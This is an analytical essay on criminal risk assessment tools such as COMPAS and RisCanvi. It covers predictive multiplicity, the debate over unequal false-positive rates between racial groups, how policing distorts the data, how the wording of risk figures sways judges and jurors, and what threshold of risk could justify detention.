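Whether someone is rated high risk can also depend on which model an agency happened to choose. Researchers can often build many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which they call predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an earlier description of the result as a "crisis of justifiability". If one model rates a person high risk and an equally accurate one would not, that person has grounds to question the decision.

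Singh and Castillo measured how often this happens with data from RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. It scores 43 facts about a prisoner to estimate his chance of returning to prison for a new crime within five years. They used the records of earlier releases to build 78 alternative models from the same facts. All 78 had similar error rates on those records. They then tested the models on 1,881 prisoners released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended.

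All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the prisoners, and two models chosen at random gave the same prediction for 91% of prisoners on average. Accuracy alone guarantees much less agreement. If 78 models were each wrong about 35% of people, pairs of them could agree as little as 54% of the time on average, according to Singh and Castillo's formula. The Catalan models agreed more often because they tended to make mistakes about the same people, even though they gave quite different weights to the 43 facts.

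The models disagreed mostly about prisoners close to the threshold, for whom a flag shows little more than that their risk is near it. A prisoner whom all 78 models flag would be flagged whichever model was used. But their agreement shows only that the 43 facts consistently indicate high risk, so he may still be a false positive.

These results may understate how much the choice of model matters elsewhere. Earlier studies found that equally accurate models built from COMPAS data disagreed substantially. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agreed more partly because they had to meet two extra requirements: signs of progress in prison could never raise a prisoner's score, and error rates had to be similar across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. All the models also used the same 43 facts, and models built from different facts would probably disagree more often.

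Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and compare it to an appeal that the prisoner wins automatically. The table compares this rule with single models that were not required to have similar error rates. The counts are approximate and were calculated from the published error rates.

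| | Flagged, did not reoffend | Not flagged, reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| **Average single model** | 574 | 93 |
| **Lowest score from 78 models** | 371 | 170 |

The rule would flag about 200 fewer people who did not reoffend and miss about 77 more who did. Some of the improvement may come from flagging fewer people. The data used to build the models left out people released between 2015 and 2018 who had not reoffended, so the models probably overestimated risk. A stricter threshold on one model might have reduced false positives by as much, but the ratings of prisoners near the threshold would still have depended on which model the prison service had picked.

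## Why false-positive rates differ between racial groups

Singh and Castillo required their Catalan models to have similar error rates across groups. COMPAS did not meet such a requirement, and in 2016 the difference between its error rates for Black and white defendants set off the best-known dispute about risk tools.

### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica article by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, opens with two arrests in Broward County. An 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record for misdemeanours had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, and COMPAS scored her 8 out of 10. A 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery had stolen $86 worth of tools from a shop, and COMPAS scored him 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was in prison for a warehouse burglary.

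Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the two defendants differed in age as well as race. In ProPublica's analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to score above "low", after adjusting for race, past crimes and later reoffending. Better evidence comes from two years of records on 6,150 Black and white defendants. ProPublica counted defendants who scored 5 or more as flagged.

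| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, of everyone assessed | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, of those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, of those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, of those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because it had flagged 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend but only 23% of the white ones. It had also missed a larger share of white reoffenders. Northpointe, the developer, replied that flagged defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend. This was true in ProPublica's own data, where 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

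Both sides had their facts right, and the gap in false-positive rates remains after accounting for the main technical objections. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, the false-positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants, which addresses some critics' objection that a score of 5 was too low to count. The flaw that Barenstein found in the data barely affects these rates. COMPAS also does not use race as an input.

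### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova's identity, which relates the false-positive rate to the positive predictive value (PPV), the base rate and sensitivity, explains much of the gap between racial groups. If a share *p* of defendants reoffend, the share of all defendants who are correctly flagged is *p* × sensitivity. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of all defendants. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

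Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 60% for both races, and only the base rates differ, as they did in Broward County.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 306 | 234 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 204 | 156 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| **False-positive rate** | **42%** | **26%** |

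A risk assessment flags a larger share of the group with the higher reoffending rate, so it also wrongly flags a larger share of that group. The false-positive rate divides those wrong flags by the number of people who don't reoffend, and they make up a smaller share of that group. Both differences raise the group's false-positive rate.

The actual gap was wider than this. The false-positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates accounts for a factor of about 1.6. The difference in sensitivity accounts for another factor of 1.4, because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white reoffenders. The slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants reduced the ratio a little.

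The identity means that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool can't have the same predictive value, false-positive rate and sensitivity for both groups. False-positive rates can still be equalised if predictive value or sensitivity is allowed to differ. Chouldechova calculates that to bring the Black false-positive rate down to the white one while keeping predictive values equal, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.

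Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed in 2016 that the conflict doesn't depend on having a threshold. They set three conditions for tools that give each person a probability of reoffending. The probabilities must be calibrated within each group, the average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who don't. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes that no tool can meet all three except in trivial cases.

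A short calculation shows why. If a group's scores are calibrated, their average equals its base rate *p*. Let *a* be the average score of people who reoffend and *b* the average score of people who don't. Then *p* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*, which rearranges to:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *b* / (1 − *a*)

If both groups have the same *a* and *b*, they must also have the same base rate. The exception is perfect prediction, where *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the right-hand side is undefined. The calculation doesn't depend on software, so it applies equally to a judge who estimates risks by instinct.

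### Whether unequal rates are unfair

The argument against unequal false-positive rates concerns people who would not have reoffended. In Broward County, the tool flagged 45% of Black defendants in this group and 23% of white defendants. If a flag leads to jail, these mistakes harm Black defendants more. Chouldechova shows that when a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for people who would not have reoffended differs between the two racial groups by that penalty times the difference in false-positive rates. If a flag meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 13.5 extra days, compared with 6.9 for their white counterparts.

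Differences in criminal records explain only part of the gap in false-positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of past offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a false-positive rate reflects the spread of risk within a group more than the way a court treats its members. If a court detains everyone with at least a 25% risk of violence, its false-positive rate for each racial group depends on how many members are above that threshold, how far above it they are, and how many are below it. Two groups with different spreads of risk will usually have different rates, even though the court applies the same standard to everyone.

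Their example is a police crackdown on minor drug offences that falls mainly on Black people. The people arrested are low-risk, so the court releases them. Using Broward County's figures, suppose police arrest another 1,000 Black people, none of whom is flagged or reoffends. False positives stay at 805, but the number of non-reoffenders rises from 1,795 to 2,795, so the false-positive rate falls from 45% to 29%. By ProPublica's measure the tool has become much fairer, although it gives every earlier defendant the same score as before and 1,000 more people have been arrested.

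Equalising the rates can also mean treating people with the same risk differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each Broward defendant's risk of a violent arrest and assumed that 25% was the right threshold for detention. The least harmful way to equalise false-positive rates was to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (They print the two figures the other way round, but they also describe the white threshold as too strict, which fits only 17%.) A court using those thresholds would jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. If most violence takes place within communities, Black residents would suffer much of the additional crime.

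A tool's designers could also equalise the false-positive rates by making its predictions about Black defendants worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel did this on paper by merging low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into groups and assigning each person their group's average risk. By the time the rates were equal, the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57 instead of 0.76.

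These examples show that unequal false-positive rates are poor evidence that a court is applying a double standard. They don't vindicate Northpointe, because a calibrated tool can still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and so scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with high default rates. A single threshold is fair only if the risk estimates are sound and mistakes are about equally harmful for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a higher threshold for Black defendants could be justified if jailing them does more social harm than jailing white defendants.

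### What philosophers have argued

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the two sides' measures have different uses. Knowing how often a flag is right helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant. Deciding what to do also requires weighing how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. She gives the example of a doctor who recommended rabies shots for a baby after the family found a bat in the house. The doctor thought infection was very unlikely but recommended the shots because untreated rabies is fatal.

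Hellman therefore looks at the balance between false positives and false negatives. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged about 1.5 Black defendants for each Black reoffender it missed, but only about 0.8 white defendants for each white reoffender it missed. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, though she doesn't think it is unfair in itself. She would prefer to respond by making the tool more accurate, which may require designers to let it take race into account when it weighs other facts. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people. She argues that American law restricts this use of race less than many designers assume.

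Almost every tool will show an imbalance in false-positive rates when base rates differ, whether or not anything is wrong with it, so the imbalance is hard to treat as a warning sign. Hellman also separates belief from action too sharply, because a difference in what a score means can directly produce unfair treatment. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a tool whose score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black ones. If a judge doesn't know this and jails everyone with an 8, the Black defendants among them have a 40% chance of being jailed needlessly, compared with 20% for the white ones.

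Long denies that equal false-positive rates in themselves have anything to do with fairness. He imagines a teacher grading two sections of a course with 30 papers each. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Bs given | Wrong Bs | Papers deserving an A | Share of those given a B |
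|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 1** | 10 | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| **Section 2** | 20 | 4 | 10 | 40% |

A student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B has been wronged by a mistake. But Long argues that he has no further complaint about being in section 2, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way in section 1. So the unequal rates don't show that the teacher treated section 2 unfairly.

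Long adds a case in which equalising false-positive rates would hurt the group it is meant to help. Suppose a court used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. The court would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants to equalise the rates, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid.

Brian Hedden, another philosopher, made a related argument in 2021 using coins. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. Suppose one room has 12 coins with a 75% chance and 8 with a 12.5% chance, while another has 10 coins with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. On average, each room will produce 10 heads and 10 tails, and the algorithm will wrongly predict heads for 3 of the 10 tails in the first room and 4 of the 10 in the second. The false-positive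 rates are 30% and 40%, even though the base rates are equal and the algorithm uses each coin's exact chance. Hedden concludes that fair predictions can have unequal false-positive rates.

Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied in 2022 that predictions about people differ from Hedden's coin example. A coin's label describes that particular coin, whereas a risk tool estimates one person's risk from other people's records, so a fairness standard that is unnecessary for coins might still be necessary for defendants. This limits how far Hedden's example applies to real tools, but it doesn't establish that unequal false-positive rates are unfair.

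Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects more broadly that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers rather than those of disadvantaged groups, because they treat bias as a departure from maximising profit. He wants researchers to measure how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. For a risk tool, that would mean comparing how much jail and crime Black and white residents experience with and without the tool, which neither of the rates in the COMPAS dispute measures.

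The most serious problem with applying Long's argument to race is that a defendant's race may have affected what is in his file, whereas a student's section doesn't affect what is in his paper. Changing only the race on a Black defendant's file would not change his COMPAS score. But if he had been white all his life, police might have stopped him less often and his file might list fewer arrests. In that case he does have a reason to wish he had belonged to the other group. Long accepts that biased policing probably distorts arrest data, but he would correct the scores for that distortion rather than equalise false-positive rates. Equalising the rates might change the scores by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction.

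### How policing affects the data

Policing can distort both the outcome a tool predicts and the facts it bases the prediction on. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, that group's recorded base rate will be too high relative to the other's.

Differences in how often police catch reoffenders could, in principle, account for the whole gap in recorded reoffending between Black and white defendants in Broward County. If 60% of both groups had reoffended, and police had caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the recorded rates would be 51% and 39%. There is no evidence that detection rates differed by that much. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violence instead of all arrests, because researchers believe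 that racial differences in enforcement affect violent crime less than minor drug offences. In their Broward data, the recorded rates of violent rearrest were 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white ones. If the true rates of violent reoffending were equal, police would have had to catch violent Black reoffenders 1.75 times as often as violent white ones to produce that gap.

Pollanen models what happens when policing distorts the facts a tool uses. Many tools count markers such as past arrests and missed court dates, and flag anyone who has enough of them. In his model, members of two groups are equally likely to commit violence. Each marker is equally common in both groups among people who will commit violence, but among people who won't, it is more common in the group that police watch more closely.

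A modest difference in how common each marker is can produce a large difference in how often harmless people are flagged. Suppose each marker appears in 15% of harmless people in one group and 35% in the other, a ratio of 2.3. If a flag requires three markers and the markers are independent, 0.34% of harmless people in the first group will be flagged and 4.3% in the second, a ratio of almost 13. Pollanen proves that in his model the ratio keeps growing as a tool counts more markers, provided the flag requires the same proportion of them.

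His main illustration uses ten markers that are somewhat correlated, and a 3% base rate of violence in both groups.

| | Less policed | More policed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people with a given marker | 15% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Flag is right | 64% | 11% |
| Number needed to detain | 1.6 | 9.1 |

The same flag is therefore correct about six times as often in the less policed group, although the two groups are equally violent. Changing the threshold can't fully fix this, because in the model the highest likelihood ratio possible for the more policed group never exceeds the highest possible for the less policed group.

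The assumption that heavier policing adds markers only to harmless people looks doubtful, since police who make more arrests will also arrest more people who later turn violent. Pollanen tries a version in which violent people in the more policed group have each marker 75% of the time instead of 68%. This is roughly what would happen if heavier policing added each marker to the same share of the violent and harmless people who lacked it. Sensitivity in that group rises to about 72%, but the gap in how often flags are right shrinks only from sixfold to about fivefold, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption.

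The size of the gap is much less certain. A likelihood ratio of 56.7 is roughly ten times what Pollanen thinks real tools achieve. With a more realistic ratio of 5, a flag would be right only 13% of the time even in the less policed group, so its accuracy could not fall nearly as far. The 64% and 11% figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate its effect in any court.

Pollanen also checks the model against the COMPAS violence score. Black defendants in Broward County had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants (3.54 against 1.96), and their false-positive rate was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). The model predicts that the ratio of false-positive rates will be larger than the ratio of risk factors. But the same pattern could appear if the groups really differed in risk. With base rates of 21% and 12%, Chouldechova's identity would make the Black false-positive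 rate almost twice the white one even if the flag had the same sensitivity and predictive value for both groups. Pollanen presents the comparison as an illustration and doesn't claim it shows the effect of policing.

Equal accuracy of general reoffending flags for both races doesn't refute the model either. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, they may add arrests to the records of harmless people, which makes flags less accurate. They may also catch more of the people who do reoffend, which makes flags look more accurate. The two effects could roughly cancel out, so that predictive values look equal in the records but differ in reality. A better test would compare likelihood ratios in places with similar levels of violence but different amounts of policing, using an outcome that depends little on police discretion. Pollanen calls for studies that compare groups with different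 exposure to policing but cites none.

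## How the wording of a risk figure affects decisions

Suppose police arrest 3% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial, and a tool separates these people from the rest as well as COMPAS did in Broward County. About 12% of the defendants it flags will be arrested for one. A probation officer could truthfully describe a flagged man's risk to the judge in four ways.

| Statement | What the judge still doesn't know |
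|---|---|
| "He is high risk." | Which act, over what period, and how likely it is |
| "12% of defendants like him will be arrested for violence." | Whether 12% is unusual |
| "88% of defendants like him will not be arrested for violence." | That 97% of all defendants won't be either |
| "He is four times as likely as the average defendant to be arrested for violence." | How likely the average defendant is |

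The second and third statements contain the same information, since either percentage follows from the other. A judge who would jail the man after hearing one and release him after hearing the other is reacting to the wording. Both statements need the base rate beside them for comparison. The fourth gives only a relative risk, so it would be just as true if the figures were 0.4% and 0.1%. For example, the Public Safety Assessment's violence flag was associated with about twice the rate of recorded violence in both Chicago and Bernalillo County, but the rate among flagged people was about 1% in one place and 9% in the other.

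"Four times as likely" also depends on the comparison group. The same man is about six times as likely to be arrested for violence as a defendant without the flag. The gap between the two comparisons can be much larger. In Fazel's review, people flagged by violence tools were more than four times as likely to be violent as people rated low risk, but only 1.3 times as likely as the average person assessed, because the tools had flagged most of the group.

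### Percentages and frequencies

Stating the same risk as "20%" or "20 out of 100" can lead to different decisions. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians read summaries of real psychiatric cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital, and whether the patient was a high, medium or low risk.

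Clinicians gave lower risk estimates when the answer form offered more choices among small probabilities. This effect persisted even when they were taught how to make such judgements or gave their answers as frequencies, so a clinician's estimate of "20%" partly reflects the choices on the form.

Clinicians also gave lower estimates when they answered in frequencies than in probabilities. But at any given level of likelihood, they considered the patient a higher risk if the figure was a frequency. A patient also seemed much more dangerous when someone else's estimate was presented as a frequency than as a comparable probability. Slovic and colleagues think this is because frequencies bring frightening images to mind. Someone who reads "20 out of 100 patients" may picture 20 people attacking somebody, while "20% likely" is harder to picture.

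Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating violence risk*, tested that explanation on 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. If images were responsible, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect as a frequency. Both made psychologists more cautious about releasing a patient, but only those who worked in forensic facilities. An effect limited to one subgroup is weaker evidence than one found in the whole sample, but this subgroup probably has the most say in whether real patients leave secure hospitals. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain because both studies used decisions on paper and nearly three-quarters of the people contacted by mail for the first study never replied.

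### What people take "high risk" to mean

*What we mean by risk*, from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, explains that "high-risk" means "a large number of people sharing these characteristics" have reoffended, not that the person definitely will. That wording could describe almost any rate. In the two New Mexico court districts, about 176 flagged cases had new violence on record, which is a large number but only one in eight of those flagged.

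Professionals don't share an exact definition of terms such as "high risk". Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008), in *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, found that 60 forensic clinicians disagreed about what nonnumerical risk terms meant. *The case against categorical risk estimates* argues that evaluators should stop using them, partly because there is no consensus on how much risk "high" denotes. Judges and practitioners nevertheless prefer categories to numbers, and two of the most widely used forensic instruments, the Static-99 and the HCR-20, require evaluators to report categories.

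Judges also differ in how much risk they require before confining someone. *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* describes a survey that asked 26 judges at what level of risk they would order someone's short-term commitment to hospital as a danger to others. They chose from five levels taken from an earlier study of psychiatric patients. Their answers varied greatly, but as a group they chose the level at which 26% of people commit a violent act. That figure is only a rough guide to what they would accept, because they had just five options. It does show that a judge can consider someone dangerous enough to confine while thinking that person will probably not hurt anyone.

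A risk label may affect a decision mainly through the chance of reoffending that a judge privately attaches to it. McPhee's *What's risk got to do with it* studied judges and probation officers deciding whether to place young offenders away from home. The judges and officers gave higher estimates of reoffending for higher risk categories, and the higher their estimate, the more likely they were to order or recommend placement. The category itself had no simple link to the decision. They relied on their own interpretation of each category instead of the reoffending rate behind it. If labels work this way, two judges who read the same label could reach different decisions even if they agreed about how much risk justifies confinement.

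Jurors in civil commitment cases may consider a man "likely" to reoffend even when the probability is very low. For *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?* (2014), Knighton, Murrie and colleagues questioned 153 Texas jurors who had just reached verdicts in 14 hearings. The law required them to decide whether a man was "likely" to commit another sexual offence, and no Texas court had defined the word. About 82% said that a 15% chance made a man likely to reoffend, and 54% said that even a 1% chance did.

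In an earlier Texas study, prosecutors charged 3.2% of released sexual offenders with a new sexual offense within about five years. A juror who considers 1% "likely" would therefore apply the word to the average man leaving prison after a sexual offense. Knighton and colleagues conclude that jurors were thinking more about the severity of the harm than its probability. The jurors may also have been justifying verdicts they had already given. Those who had heard lower risk estimates at trial were more likely to accept a very low chance as enough, which fits either explanation.

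Replacing the word "high" with a number may not solve the problem. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* describes a study in which Jorge Varela and colleagues gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a short tutorial on the Static-99R. Each person then read about a sexual offender with a score of either 1 or 6. The report explained the score as a category such as "high", as a comparison with other sexual offenders, or as the share of men with that score who had reoffended.

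People who saw the category rated the high scorer as more dangerous than the low scorer. The difference was small among people who saw the comparison, and those who saw the reoffending rate rated the two men almost identically. People also rated the high scorer as notably more dangerous when they saw the category than when they saw either kind of number.

The experiment shows that labels made people see a difference between the men, but not that the difference they saw was the right size. It therefore doesn't show that labels communicate risk better than numbers do. The results are also fairly imprecise, because only about 35 people read each version.

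Prior beliefs are a likely reason the numbers had so little effect. Nearly everyone in the experiment thought the man would probably reoffend, whatever the report said. Knighton and colleagues cite a survey in which the public guessed that almost three-quarters of sexual offenders reoffend, while a review of more than 28,000 offenders found a recorded rate of 11.5% over about six years. Someone who expects three-quarters to reoffend may dismiss a low figure as a mistake. Including the base rate would at least show them that a low figure is normal.

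### Selective figures on both sides

Critics of risk tools often quote the share of flagged people who don't offend, such as the roughly nine in ten people with the Public Safety Assessment's violence flag who have no new violent arrest. For a rare crime, this share would be large even with a much better tool, but without the base rate it sounds like proof that the tool doesn't work.

Angwin and colleagues introduced COMPAS to a wide audience as software used "to predict future criminals". That wording suggests a verdict on each person, so anyone who does not reoffend seems to prove the software wrong. Courts invite the same misunderstanding when they use "high risk" without a number.

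Promoters more often quote an improvement without saying what the starting point was. On 29 October 2026, Michigan's Department of Corrections announced a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels, developed with help from the technology nonprofit Recidiviz. The department expects the system to predict a prisoner's risk of violence about 30% more accurately, according to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. The department began piloting it in some men's prisons on 1 December. A wrong forecast can do serious harm, because prisoners at higher security levels have less freedom of movement and may lose access to job training or higher education.

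Cartwright (2026) pointed out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the announcement contains no explanation of how the 30% was calculated. The figure could mean very different things. Suppose the old system assessed 1,000 prisoners and flagged 200 of them, and that 100 of the 1,000 became violent, including 40 who had been flagged.

| What improves by 30% | Old system | New system |
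|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged prisoners who become violent | 20% | 26% |
| Share of violent prisoners flagged | 40% | 52% |
| Prisoners put in the wrong group | 220 | 154 |
| Share of all prisoners put in the right group | 78% | 101% |

The last meaning is impossible for this system, though it would be possible for a less accurate one. The third is possible but takes no skill at prediction, since a system that flagged nobody would make 55% fewer mistakes than the old system. Under the first meaning, about three-quarters of the flagged prisoners would still not become violent.

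The claim also changed in news coverage. On 7 December, Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) described the pilot's goal as reducing the risk of future violence by 30%. Reducing violence is different from predicting it better, because a better forecast prevents violence only if staff act on it effectively. The department's release also cites a 77% national rise in assaults on prison staff between 2019 and 2024, but does not give the number of assaults in either year. The department describes the pilot as a test of how well the tool performs before any wider use. If it publishes the four raw counts for the old and new systems, readers can work out what the 30% means.

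### Proposed wording for risk reports

Pollanen proposes printing a warning on any report that uses a violence flag in a detention decision. Its first statement would be that the flag "does NOT mean the defendant will be violent". The rest assumes a likelihood ratio of about 4 and a base rate of about 3%. Under those assumptions, the flag is correct about 1 time in 9 (11%), which is well below "more likely than not", and a court would have to detain 9 flagged defendants to prevent one violent offence. Pollanen also recommends that courts not rely on the label for high-confidence detention decisions when fewer than 20% of flagged people commit the predicted act.

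The warning would be clearly better than "high risk" alone, but it doesn't define violence or give the follow-up period. It includes the base rate only as a technical assumption, and few judges will work out from a likelihood ratio of 4 that a flagged defendant is almost four times as likely as average to be arrested for violence. A judge could easily conclude that the flag means nothing.

The single figure of 11% also looks more certain than it is. Pollanen's confidence interval for COMPAS's likelihood ratio implies a range of 9% to 15% at a 3% base rate, and figures for other tools may fall outside that range. A judge might also mistake the comparison with "more likely than not" for a legal test, which Pollanen says it is not.

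A fair statement needs the predicted act, the period, the share of flagged people who commit the act, the base rate and the uncertainty. For the Public Safety Assessment's violence flag in the two New Mexico districts, it could read:

> Of every 100 cases with this flag, about 13 had new violence on record in the four months or so before trial, and 87 did not. Among all cases, flagged or not, the figure was about 6 in 100. The true figure for flagged cases may be from 11 to 15 in 100, and some violence is never recorded.

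Giving both the 13 and the 87 saves the reader from working out the second number and keeps the writer from choosing only the more alarming or more reassuring one. Using "in 100" throughout also matters because frequencies can seem more frightening than percentages, so a report that gave the flagged rate as a frequency and the base rate as a percentage could exaggerate the difference. The range of 11 to 15 allows for chance variation and for the possibility that some flagged defendants spent the whole period in jail. A fuller version would add that many of the released defendants were under supervision.

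It is unclear whether better wording would change real decisions. Pollanen did not test his warning on judges. McPhee's findings give some reason to think it would, because judges who act on their own estimate of reoffending might act differently if the report corrected that estimate. Varela's experiment suggests otherwise, because its readers largely ignored the reoffending rates. Any effect is also likely to be limited where judges give the scores little weight, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found they often do.

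A graph may help some readers more than additional text would. *Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication* tested four kinds of graph with 442 students, who recommended security levels for two offenders whose risk differed by one category on a statistical scale. The study measured whether students assigned the riskier man to tighter security. Students who were less comfortable with numbers distinguished most clearly between the two men when they saw a simple bar graph of the probabilities.

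## How likely a crime must be before detention is justified

A judge may learn from a well-worded report that police will arrest about 12 in 100 defendants with a certain flag for violence before trial, but must still decide whether that risk is high enough to jail someone. Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants* observed in 2018 that American bail reformers had barely debated this question, even as they tied detention to risk scores. The risks behind the labels were often modest. Defendants in the top band of the federal courts' tool had a 10% chance of any new arrest before trial, and Florida's high-risk defendants had a 16% chance within six months.

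Courts often merge this question with another one, which is how firmly the state must prove the risk.

### The size of the risk and the strength of the proof

A fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six. Testing the die can make someone sure of that figure, but it doesn't make a six more likely. Similarly, a court could be certain that a man has a one-in-three chance of becoming violent. The standard of proof determines how sure the court must be of that figure.

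American law has three main standards of proof. In most civil cases, a claim need only be more likely true than false. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and "clear and convincing evidence" falls in between. In a survey published in 1982, the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff asked federal judges to express these standards as percentages. Their answers averaged about 90% for proof beyond reasonable doubt and about 75% for clear and convincing evidence.

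Miller and Morris argue that the state can prove dangerousness to any of these standards of proof if the law defines it properly. They would define it as belonging to a group whose rate of violence is unacceptably high, given how serious the violence would be and how much liberty the state would take away to prevent it. Prosecutors would then have to prove the group's rate of violence and the facts that put a man in the group. They could prove beyond reasonable doubt, for example, that he belongs to a group of whom one in three will be violent. But if the law requires proof that he himself will more likely than not hurt someone, the state can almost never meet even the weakest standard, because the best long-term predictions Miller and Morris knew of were right only one time in three.

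Miller and Morris are right to separate the two questions, but they make the second look too easy. They treat the group's rate as a fact that a court can simply establish, like a broken bone, but a measured rate is less certain. In the largest category of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, 35% of 116 people were violent again. Allowing only for chance variation in a sample of that size, a court could be about 75% sure that the true rate was at least 32%, and 90% sure that it was at least 29%. The same data therefore establish a lower rate under a stricter standard of proof. Doubts about whether the rate holds in another place or decade could lower it much further. Miller and Morris concede that research of the quality they want seldom exists, and suggest that courts may have to accept "good enough" science.

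The law needs a rule about proof as well as a rule about risk, because the same overall probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. Suppose reliable records put one man in a group with a 30% rate of violence. For a second man, the court has a file that is 60% likely to be about him. If it is, he belongs to a group with a 50% rate of violence, and if it isn't, he is almost certainly harmless. His overall chance of violence is therefore also about 30% (60% of 50%). Both men would exceed a 25% threshold for detention, but only the first man's risk would rest on clear and convincing evidence, because being 60% sure that the file is about the second man falls short of that standard.

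### A threshold from the cost of errors

A threshold for the size of the risk follows from how much weight one gives to the two possible mistakes. The state may detain someone who would have hurt nobody, or release someone who commits a violent crime. Let *p* be the chance that a person will commit the crime, and suppose that a missed crime is *k* times as bad as a needless detention. Releasing him has an expected cost of *p* × *k*, and detaining him has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Detention costs less when:

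*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If a missed violent crime is twice as bad as a needless detention, *k* is 2 and the threshold is one in three. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one in two.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With that ratio, *k* is one-tenth and the threshold is 91%. The legal scholar Alex Stein, whom Meyerson discusses, uses the same reasoning to set the threshold for a criminal conviction at about 90%. But Blackstone didn't apply his ratio to prevention. According to Mayson, Blackstone accepted many more mistakes in preventive restraint than in punishment, though he never said how many.

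The formula understates the harm of detention because it counts only the harm to people who would not have offended. Someone who would have offended also loses his freedom and may lose his job or home. Before trial, the law presumes him innocent. If detention counts as a harm of 1 for everyone detained, it is worthwhile only when *p* × *k* is greater than 1. With a crime still counting as 2, the threshold rises from one in three to one in two.

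Like the number needed to detain, the formula also assumes that detention prevents the crime altogether, when it may only delay it. If detention prevents only a share *e* of the predicted crimes, the condition becomes:

*p* > 1 / (*k* × *e*)

When *k* is 2 and detention prevents half of the crimes, the threshold is 100%, so no risk short of certainty would be enough.

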